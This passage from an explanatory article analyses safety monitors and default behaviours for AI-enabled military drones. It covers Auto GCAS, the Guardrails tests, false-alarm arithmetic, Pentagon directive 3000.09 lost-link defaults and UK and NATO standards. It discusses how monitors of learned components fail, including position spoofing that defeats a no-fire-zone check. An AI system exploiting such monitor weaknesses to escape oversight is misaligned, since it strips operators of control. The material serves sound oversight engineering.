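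The pilot is the complex function in this system. The monitor continually predicts the path the jet would follow if the recovery maneuver began immediately, and compares it with a stored terrain map. When that path comes within a set buffer of the terrain, the backup takes over. On the F-16 the maneuver is always a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, so engineers could verify it in advance and pilots know what to expect.

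The system's requirements have an order of priority, described by Hobbs and colleagues:

| Priority | Requirement | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do no harm | Stays off during aerial refueling, at very low speed, or when a system it depends on has failed |
| 2 | Do not interfere | Stays off during landings; the pilot can switch it off or reduce its buffers |
| 3 | Prevent collisions | Pulls up when the predicted recovery path meets the terrain |

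Preventing collisions comes last among the collision avoidance system's priorities because a recovery maneuver during refueling could cause a crash, and pilots will switch off a system that annoys them. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably be enough to make pilots switch it off. To find out when a maneuver would feel premature, a 1995 study had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they stopped feeling comfortable. The engineers concluded that the system should wait until no more than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery became impossible. The student's jet was falling at about 900 feet per second, so it would drop about 1,350 feet in that time.

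This order suits a pilot who is usually awake and right about where the ground is, but it would need changes for a learned component. If Auto GCAS loses a sensor, it shuts down and leaves the pilot in charge. On an uncrewed aircraft, that would leave the unverified software flying with nothing to check it, so a failed monitor should be a reason to return home. There is no pilot to get annoyed and turn the monitor off, but a commander might do so if the drones keep breaking off their missions.

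Published counts of aircraft saved differ. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, also officially counts one F-22 saved in June 2020, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* gives the highest total, 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The laboratory and the company don't date their counts, so the current number may be higher.

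Before the system was introduced, flying an undamaged jet into the ground caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. The saves are strong evidence that the recovery works, but they don't show how often the system pulls up needlessly or fails to act when it should.

Popular Science reports that all active F-22s, nearly all of the Air Force's F-35As and about two thirds of its F-16s carry the system. Even for this well-understood problem, *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) notes that no unclassified study offers a complete, certifiable design that avoids needless activations, stays within the aircraft's abilities and adapts in real time.

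### Testing a monitor against a stubborn pilot

A newer monitor called Guardrails takes control gradually instead of switching all at once. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested it in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that can also fly under the control of AI. The aircraft follows a mixture of two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

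The backup is a level turn through 180 degrees. The weight λ is close to 0 when the jet is far from its limits and rises to 1 as the safety margin h disappears:

λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how sharply the backup takes over as the margin h shrinks. If h is measured in seconds and β is 0.5, the backup has less than 1% of the control at 10 seconds, 14% at 4 seconds, 61% at 1 second and 100% at zero.

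In five flights, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The jet stayed between its 18,700-foot floor and 22,700-foot ceiling and inside its airspace boundary. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, although the g-force went slightly over its limit of 4. The monitor had limited the command, but the real controls overshot in a way that its simplified model of the aircraft did not predict. The monitor also stepped in rather early near the altitude floor, and the jet bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against it.

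The results are encouraging for steering, but Singletary runs a company that turns this research into products, and nobody has published a comparable test of Guardrails on a full-size jet flown by AI. In theory, it shouldn't matter whether a person or a program issues the commands, but a program can change them faster than a pilot can, which might make overshoots like the one in g-force worse.

Blending commands also can't help with the decision to fire. It can make an aircraft turn less sharply than its pilot wants, but a missile is either launched or not.

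### Is this truck an ambulance?

Whether a monitor can help depends on whether a simple rule can check the decision.

| Question | What the monitor compares | Can a simple rule answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the aircraft too low? | Predicted path and terrain map | Yes |
| Is it about to leave its approved area? | Predicted path and boundary | Yes |
| Is it flying too fast? | Speed and limit | Yes |
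| Is the aim point in a no-fire zone? | Aim point and list of protected places | Yes, if the list is current |
| Has permission to attack expired? | Clock and time limit | Yes |
| Is this truck an ambulance? | Image and everything that makes a vehicle an ambulance | No |
| Are the people beside it surrendering? | Image and human behavior | No |

For example, a no-fire zone can protect a hospital whose position planners know. If a warhead is dangerous within 200 meters and could land up to 30 meters from its aim point, the monitor blocks any aim point within 230 meters of the building. The monitor doesn't need to recognize the hospital, but it needs a reliable position for the drone, so an enemy who falsifies that position can defeat it. A no-fire zone also can't protect an ambulance on the road, because planners can't list its positions in advance.

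A program could use a second recognition model to check the first. But the second model is also a learned component and may make the same mistakes, so this is a form of voting rather than a simple check. Rules can still catch some absurd labels. If software labels a vehicle as a tank and it is moving at 150 kilometers an hour, the label is almost certainly wrong. But a speed rule would not catch an ambulance mislabeled as an army truck if it were moving at a normal speed for a truck.

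Firing also fails Sha's condition for accepting a command that might be wrong, because the system must be able to recover afterwards. A quadcopter that flies 3 meters closer to a boundary can still stop, but a missile that has left its rack can't return, and the operator may not be able to divert it in time. The monitor therefore has to check a shot before the weapon fires, and if the monitor can't check what the target is, a person has to.

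Limits can also conflict. A drone flying low near a border may have to choose between hitting a hill and crossing the border. Hobbs and colleagues describe a NASA-linked design style with separate monitors, in which the aircraft deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, and may cross the border while avoiding the hill. A single monitor that handles both limits could find a turn that respects them, but it takes more work to build and verify. For a drone near a front line, the designer has to decide which limit the drone should break, given that crossing the line could lead to its loss and hitting the hill certainly would.

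### When nine alarms in ten are false

Suppose one decision in 1,000 by a learned component is unsafe. A monitor catches 99% of these, and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. In 100,000 decisions, 100 are unsafe and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 safe decisions. The weapon therefore switches to its fallback 1,098 times, and 91% of those switches are needless.

If the fallback is harmless, such as a test drone hovering over an empty range, the needless switches cost only time. If it is dangerous, they can do more harm than the errors that the monitor prevents. Let Lu be the expected deaths from an unsafe decision and Lb the expected deaths from a switch to the fallback. The monitor saves lives only if

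99 × Lu > 1,098 × Lb

so the fallback has to be less than about 9% as dangerous as the unsafe decision. That is also the share of switches that are justified, and the two figures always match.

| Safe decisions wrongly flagged | Needless switches per 100,000 decisions | Share of switches that are needless | Fallback must be less dangerous than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999 | 91% | 9% of an unsafe decision |
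| 0.1% | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9% | 91% |

In the earlier example of a drone guarding an outpost, a wrong shot kills three civilians, and locking the weapons during an attack leads to two soldiers' deaths on average. For the monitor to be worth using, each switch to the fallback can then cause at most 0.27 expected deaths. The monitor therefore causes more deaths than it prevents if more than about 14% of the switches happen during an attack. The share could easily be that high, since a guard drone makes most of its firing decisions during attacks, when smoke and damaged vehicles also make false alarms more likely. That is a reason to find a better fallback, such as asking an operator, or a more precise monitor, but not to let the drone fire unchecked.

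Needless switches to the fallback become a bigger problem as the learned component improves. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of unsafe decisions and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If only one decision in 10,000 is unsafe, about 99% of the monitor's switches are needless, and it may do more harm than good unless the fallback is about 100 times safer than an unsafe decision. Engineers who improve the component therefore have to improve the monitor too, mainly by reducing false alarms. Over a million decisions, cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% avoids about 9,000 needless switches, while raising the catch rate from 99% to 99.9% stops only about one more unsafe decision.

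False alarms also become more frequent when a component makes more decisions per second. If it makes ten a second and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, the monitor triggers the fallback about every ten seconds. Requiring three flags in a row would cut false alarms to one in a million if the errors were independent, but consecutive images look almost the same, so the errors usually repeat. It would also add 0.2 seconds of delay, in which a drone at 30 meters per second travels 6 meters.

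The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the fallback. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a lift whose doors reopen needlessly is a small nuisance because people can take the stairs, but a lift that fails to detect someone in the doorway can injure them. Its sensor should therefore flag anything doubtful. Auto GCAS has to be far more selective, because a needless maneuver interrupts the mission. The case for being selective is even stronger when the fallback can kill, as when a guard drone locks its weapons.

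A monitor also adds hardware and software that can fail, and gives an enemy something new to attack. Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance where a simpler controller would do the job, and don't regard it as a substitute for confidence in the main program.

### How much rigor for a trained model?

Under MIL-STD-882E, software that could kill someone, with no reliable safeguard to prevent it, needs the highest level of rigor, including an analysis of its code. Nagy and Sivapragasam, who work on weapon safety for the US Navy, concluded that it would probably be impossible to do all the required work on a trained model. They wrote in 2021 that there was no guidance on analyzing the safety of functions that use trained models, and that this would keep the Navy from certifying weapons with such functions.

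The paper proposes two remedies. One is to give the model less control, so that a person or another system has to complete its commands and several independent safeguards back it up. This removes the need for the code analysis. The other is to write new tasks specifically for machine learning. The Navy's weapon safety office funded the work and was to publish the full list of tasks separately.

The tasks were developed using an invented system in which two robots each carry a hazardous package to the same person. The robots follow satellite navigation for most of the way, then switch to a model that recognizes the recipient in camera and infrared images. Other people nearby look similar, and delivery to the wrong person counts as a Catastrophic mishap. A guided weapon with a seeker poses much the same problem. The safety questions include whether a method without AI could do the job, how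 far performance figures can be trusted outside the conditions of the training data, and what it means to analyze a design that even its developer doesn't fully understand.

Lowering the required rigor for a function that could kill takes several safeguards against the particular mishap, so adding one monitor isn't enough. Three separate altitude monitors, for example, don't prevent a drone from mistaking an ambulance for a target. The practical safeguard against mistaken identity is a person, who can't check the target if the drone has no communications link.

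The Pentagon's guide likewise doesn't relax the requirements for AI, but it recommends keeping learned behavior within limits that are defined, predictable and verifiable. This should shorten testing, because engineers can concentrate on what the component might do inside those limits. Accepting such limits makes sense for a component that steers, but one that recognizes targets can do most of its harm while staying within them.

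### Learning after the tests

A learned component can also change after testing if it keeps learning in service. Under the Department of Defense's guide, newly learned behavior should not affect safety functions until someone has validated it. The drone can record what it has learned for engineers to study later, but it continues to act on the version they tested. Operators should also be able to switch learning off.

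The guide isn't entirely consistent about whether a system may use new behavior before it is validated. One passage rules this out, but another allows learning during a mission if the expected benefit justifies the risk of using "non-validated decision logic". The passages can be reconciled only if the permission is limited to functions that don't affect safety, such as adjusting a route to save fuel. Even a route change could affect safety if a drone has to keep enough fuel to get home.

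Identical machines also become different when they learn in service. If 100 drones leave the factory with the same model and each learns from its own missions, a test of one is weak evidence about the other 99. The guide therefore suggests validating new behavior and then considering whether to copy it to all machines of the same type. Copying makes a test of one machine informative about the others again, but it also spreads any mistake that the validation missed to the whole fleet.

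A monitor makes updates easier because a fixed altitude limit still holds after engineers retrain the model. For this reason, the 2021 version of F3269 allows upgrades to the complex function after certification. But a new version could stay within every limit the monitor checks and still be worse at recognizing ambulances, so engineers have to repeat the recognition tests after every update.

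## How does a program write a default behavior into its requirements?

A monitor can detect that a weapon is about to cross a limit, but someone still has to specify what the weapon does next. In a US program, that behavior belongs in the requirements, which list what the contractor must deliver and what testers must check. Pentagon policy sets some conditions but leaves the program to make the hardest choice, whether the weapon should hold fire or carry on.

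### End the engagement, ask, or carry on

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires a weapon that can't complete an engagement as intended to end it or get input from the operator. A weapon without a link can't get that input, so the directive seems to make holding fire the default whenever contact fails.

However, the directive's glossary defines a failure as any real or perceived loss of intended function, and lists jamming, decoys and degraded communications among the causes. Programs must minimize failures. The department explains this as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as seeking the lowest possible risk by "never engaging targets". A weapon that locks itself at every doubt would always end its engagements as required, but it might never meet its objectives.

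The two requirements are compatible if the commander's intentions cover a loss of contact. Suppose a commander wants a guard drone to keep defending an outpost for 20 minutes without a link, but only against incoming drones. Carrying on is then the intended behavior, and the drone has to stop after 20 minutes or when the only target is not a drone. If nobody considered in advance what the drone should do without a link, carrying on can't be called intended. The program therefore has to get an answer from the weapon's users before engineers write the software.

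The program also has to put numbers on "acceptable levels" and "mission objectives", because the department gives none. In the earlier invented example, drones guarding an outpost lost their links 1,000 times, and 10 of those times an attack arrived before the link returned.

| Default without a link | Wrong shots | Attacks stopped, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the weapons | 0 | 0 |
| Keep defending | 2 | 5 |

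If the program demands that the drones stop at least four of the ten attacks and allows at most three wrong shots, only the defending default passes. If it allows at most one wrong shot, neither default passes. Then either the engineers need a better design, such as a backup radio that keeps the operator in contact, or the users have to relax one of the requirements. A program that limits only wrong shots will never discover this conflict, because locking the weapons always passes.

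### Who has to approve it

The choice of default can also determine who must approve the weapon. The department exempts some weapons from senior review, including those that defend staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people. Operators must be able to step in before the damage becomes unacceptable, "including in the event of a weapon system failure". The department lists jamming as a cause of failure, so a guard drone that keeps firing after jamming has cut off its operator probably doesn't qualify for the exemption. Locking the weapons is the easier default to get approved, as it is under MIL-STD-882.

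Senior officials review the weapon twice. Before formal development, three of them must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer. At this stage they verify that the weapon is designed to end an engagement or ask the operator when it can't meet the commander's intentions, and that its design and planned use together account for risks to anyone who isn't a target.

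Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official. The three officials now need results, including those from tests under realistic conditions with possible enemy action, and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it does something unintended. An approval doesn't cover a later variant whose algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially. Changing an approved drone's default from locking to defending could therefore require both reviews again.

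Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 edition grew from 15 pages to 24 without imposing major new limits on autonomous weapons. It added a working group to advise programs and a flowchart for working out whether a weapon needs the review.

The deputy secretary's waiver for urgent military need covers only the senior review by three officials. The duty to end the engagement or ask the operator, the testing rules and the legal review are in other parts of the directive and still apply, so a program that gets the waiver still needs a default behavior.

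Outsiders can't see which defaults the officials have accepted. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### Mapping the states

For testing, the department uses a state transition matrix, which shows how a weapon can move from one state to another. A simple one for an armed drone might look like this, with each cell showing who or what can cause the change:

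| From | To locked | To armed | To circling without a link | To returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | | Operator only | Software | Operator or software |
| Armed | Operator or software | | Software, after locking | Operator or software, after locking |
| Circling without a link | Operator, once contact returns | Never | | Software, when the timer ends |
| Returning | Operator | Never | Never | |

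The "never" entries in the "to armed" column mean that after losing contact, a drone can fire again only once an operator has taken control of it and then armed it with a separate order. The Patriot batteries of April 2003 lacked this protection.

Adding a fifth state, "defending without a link", to a system with four gives testers 20 possible transitions between states to check instead of 12. If a program adds a state after the weapon's initial operational test, the Pentagon's test office can require more testing of that state, and a change to the matrix may mean a new operational test of the whole system. The office has less capacity for this work than it did when the department wrote the directive, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it to 46 people, about half its previous size, in May 2025.

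The directive is also due to change under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), although *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still treated the 2023 edition as current almost three weeks after the September deadline. Yearly reviews follow, so a weapon that takes five years to develop could go through five of them. Its program should write out the default in full, because the meaning of a requirement to "comply with the current directive" could change during development.

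### "If appropriate and feasible"

The Department of Defense gives more detailed advice about fallbacks in its 2021 guide to uncrewed systems. The advice takes the form of precepts, which are short recommendations that use the word "should". If a program departs from one, it should record an engineering reason, and the official who accepts the resulting risk should review it. Six precepts deal directly with fallbacks:

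| Subject | What the department recommends | What the program still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Abort order | The operator can abort the mission "if appropriate and feasible" | Until what moment an abort must be possible |
| Abort function | The design includes one that leads to a safe state | Which state, in each phase of the mission |
| Serious failure | The system moves to a safe state and mode chosen in advance | Which failures count |
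| Lost control link | The system moves to a "safe (or acceptable risk)" state while it tries to reconnect | How long it tries, and what it does then |
| Recovery points | The operator can set alternatives before or during the mission | What happens if the link fails before an update |
| Recovery | The design allows safe recovery, if the program intends recovery | Whether unused weapons come home |

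The qualifier "if appropriate and feasible" applies to the operator's ability to abort but not to the recommendation to build an abort function. This is reasonable, since an order can arrive too late even when the function works. But a program could also use "feasible" to excuse a missing feature. If it leaves out a data link to save money, it can record that aborting after launch isn't feasible. A numerical requirement would prevent this, for example that an operator must be able to divert the missile until 10 seconds before impact.

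The word "abort" also needs a definition, because the guide groups it with self-destruction, sterilization, disabling and rendering safe, which have very different results over a city. The department recommends separating the abort control from the AI software, and suggests that the control may need its own command path so that one fault can't disable both.

"Safe state" is just as vague, because the guide allows for several safe states, and a combination of modes can include both safe and unsafe ones. The words "or acceptable risk" in the precept on lost links imply that there may be no safe state available. Testers therefore can't check a requirement to "enter a safe state" until the program names the state.

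The guide also has a rule that a program could use for the guard drone. A weapon should fire only with human consent, or with the consent of its controlling software under criteria that an operator has set or verified beforehand, such as a place, a time or an event. For the underlying policy, the guide cites paragraphs 4.c and 4.d of the directive, but those numbers come from the 2012 edition, so a program has to find the equivalent passages in the 2023 text.

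### Sixteen defaults for one drone

Suppose a program is buying a propeller-driven drone that cruises at 50 meters per second and carries two guided missiles. An operator approves each shot, and the missiles stay locked in transit. On the ground, any fault leaves the drone parked with its weapons locked. In the air, four events trigger a default:

| Trigger | In transit | Searching for targets | Shot approved, not yet fired | Guarding an outpost |
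|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link lost | Circle, then return | Lock, circle, then return | Fire if the target track is unbroken and the approval is under 10 seconds old; otherwise lock | Lock, or defend for a set time if the commander chose that before launch |
| Position unreliable | Operator steers | Lock; operator steers | Lock; ask the operator | Operator confirms each target on video |
| Monitor tripped | Simple autopilot takes over; return | Lock; ask the operator | Cancel the approval; ask the operator | Operator confirms each target on video |
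| Fuel low | Return or go to a nearer recovery point | Lock and return | Fire if that takes under 30 seconds, then return | Warn the outpost, then return |

Each trigger also needs a limit, a rule about who can change that limit, and an instruction for when the problem clears. The values here are invented:

| Trigger | Limit | Who may change it before launch | When the problem clears |
|---|---|---|---|
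| Link lost | Lock after 5 seconds; circle for 10 minutes | Mission commander can set the circling time from 0 to 30 minutes | Drone keeps to its route and reports; weapons stay locked until the operator takes control and unlocks them |
| Position unreliable | Estimated error above 200 meters | Mission commander, but only to a smaller error | Two position sources agree for 60 seconds, then the operator can unlock |
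| Monitor tripped | Immediate | Nobody in the field | Learned component stays off until a person approves it |
| Fuel low | Fuel to get home plus 30 minutes | Mission commander, but only to a larger reserve | Contact adds no fuel, but the operator can choose another recovery point |

The commander can adjust a limit only within a range that testers have covered, and can make some limits stricter but not looser. An approval to fire given before a break in contact is void when the link returns. The manufacturer can't change these rules on its own after delivery. The White House memorandum requires the government to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on. That covers a remote off switch and a software update that changes a default.

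The 5-second limit is a compromise. Suppose the link drops 20 times per mission for an average of 4 seconds, and the chance of a dropout lasting longer than t seconds is e^(−t/4). About 29% of dropouts would last more than 5 seconds, so the weapons would lock about six times per mission. With a 10-second limit, they would lock fewer than twice. While the drone is searching, the operator needs only one more command to undo a needless lock, so the shorter limit is reasonable. Over an outpost under attack, 10 seconds may be better, because unlocking the weapons could take several seconds and the soldiers may be unable to wait.

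Two or more of the four triggers can also occur together, in 11 possible combinations. Across four phases, that makes 44 situations the table doesn't cover. Two rules deal with most of them. The weapons lock if any active trigger requires it, and low fuel overrides any instruction to circle.

The hardest case is a lost link combined with an unreliable position, because the default for an unreliable position depends on an operator the drone can't reach. The drone then needs another default, such as locking its weapons and using its own motion sensors to fly a stored heading towards open ground away from the front.

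### Turning one cell into a testable sentence

In a US military contract, "shall" marks a binding requirement. The cell for a drone that loses its link while searching could become:

*If the drone is searching for targets and has received no valid operator signal for 5 seconds, it shall lock both missiles within 1 second and keep them locked until an operator sends a new command to unlock them.*

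"The drone shall enter a safe state if it loses its link" is much weaker, because a contractor could argue that a drone circling with armed missiles complies. The longer sentence gives a condition, an action and a time that an instrument can record. The words "valid operator signal" matter because a link can carry heavy traffic without delivering orders, as in the Chancellorsville accident. The word "new" prevents the drone from acting on an old command that arrives late.

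The evidence has to come from several sources. Engineers can read the code, which the military's system safety standard calls for here if nothing else can prevent a fatal mistake. They can also connect the drone's computer to a test bench and interrupt the signal thousands of times. To show with 95% confidence that the lock fails less than once in 1,000 times, as with a flight termination system, the program needs 2,995 trials without a failure. These would take about 50 hours on a bench at one minute each, or about 500 hours in flight at 10 minutes each. A practical plan runs these trials on the bench and uses perhaps 60 flight trials to check that the bench matches the real aircraft, since 60 successes alone would rule out only a failure rate above about 5%.

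Repeating the same interruption 2,995 times would prove little, because software usually responds the same way to the same input. The trials have to vary the timing, the length of the dropout and the messages in transit. Suppose a flaw like the Fire Scout's in 2010 appears only if a command arrives within a particular tenth of a second during a 10-second sequence. A test that sends the command at a random moment has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, so testers need about 300 such trials for a 95% chance. If they step through the sequence at intervals of a twentieth of a second, they are certain to find it within about 200 trials.

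The department requires tests in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries", so some trials should use a jammer whose operator is trying to defeat the drone. The program also needs a requirement that the weapons don't lock during dropouts shorter than 5 seconds, because otherwise a drone that locked its weapons permanently would pass. Testers also have to cut the link to a guard drone during a mock attack, since that is the only way to measure how much protection the outpost loses under the chosen default.

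In December 2024 the Pentagon's test office issued a manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, the stage in which troops use a weapon under realistic conditions. In February 2025 the research and engineering office issued a guidebook on developmental testing, the earlier stage in which engineers look for faults. The 2026 memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing AI by early October, but officials review these before publication "where appropriate", so some may never become public.

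Wood and Hamilton point out that the testing a review needs can take longer than building the next version of a learned model. They want to embed legal and operational advisers in defense companies, at each company's discretion, so that review runs alongside development. This would help a program find a bad default early, when it is easy to change. But it relies on companies to ask for advice, and wouldn't shorten the tests.

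Keeping the default in ordinary code, separate from the learned component, would shorten some of the tests, because retraining a recognition model wouldn't change the lock's code. The department still requires checks that software changes haven't degraded critical safety features, but it favors automated tools for these checks. With five test benches, the 50-hour series would take 10 hours and could run overnight after every update.

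### Britain and NATO

British programs have to present the same default in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The contractor prepares it under Defence Standard 00-56, the UK Ministry of Defence's main safety standard. For the searching drone, the safety case might include the claim that locking the weapons endangers nobody because no troops depend on the drone in that phase. A reviewer can challenge that claim by asking what happens when the drone is over an outpost. In a US hazard list, the same assumption can go unstated because nobody has to write it down.

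A safety case can also be wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and broke up, killing all 14 people on board. An independent review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed serious fire hazards. It failed because the people involved assumed the old aircraft was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork. A program that already favors one default behavior could make the same mistake by assuming that the default is safe.

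In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that makes named senior officers responsible for the use of AI. British policy also requires "context-appropriate" human involvement in weapons that select and attack targets. Like the US directive's requirement for "appropriate" human judgment, this leaves the people running the program to decide what a guard drone should do when it has no link.

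NATO's rules are more specific about flying than about firing weapons. STANAG 4671, its airworthiness standard for large fixed-wing drones, requires a strategy for when the command link is lost, and the flight manual must describe that strategy. The standard doesn't cover releasing weapons or flight that the crew can't predict, so it would apply to the circling and the return in the table, but not to the lock or the learned component.

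NATO's 2021 principles for military AI, which cover weapons, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The US directive has a nearly identical principle. This safeguard works when somebody can see the problem and switching the system off is harmless. Both conditions may fail when a drone loses its link over an outpost under attack.

### Can a table foresee combat?

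An experienced commander might object that a contractor writing a table years earlier can't foresee a battle. The table's 16 cells don't cover a drone that loses its link while the outpost below is evacuating, or while friendly troops in captured vehicles are approaching it.

Supporters of preset defaults can reply that the commander adjusts the table for each mission and knows where troops, villages and enemy jammers are likely to be. The triggers also concern the drone's own condition, which varies much less than combat does. A drone low on fuel, for example, has only a few places to go, whatever the combat situation. Without a table, the drone would still default to whatever its software happens to do, which nobody would have chosen or tested.

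The reply is convincing for most of the table, but giving commanders more choice also makes the system harder to test and use. If the program offered six settings with three options each, a commander could configure the drone in 729 ways, far more than testers could examine thoroughly. Crews also overlook settings, as they did with the Predator B's lost-link altitude on the US border and Patriot's automatic mode in 2003. Three tested profiles, for instance one each for open ground, populated areas and defending troops, would give a commander most of the benefit with much less to test and remember.

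The objection is strongest for the guard drone, because the right action depends on conditions on the ground, which the commander knew only at launch. Suppose there is a 10% chance each hour that something changes the right choice, such as friendly troops arriving from an unexpected direction. The chance that the commander's choice is still right is 81% after two hours and 0.9⁶, or about 53%, after six. The setting to keep defending should therefore expire after an hour or two unless the operator renews it while the link works. The soldiers at the outpost also need to know when it expires, so they can ready their own weapons before the drone stops defending them.
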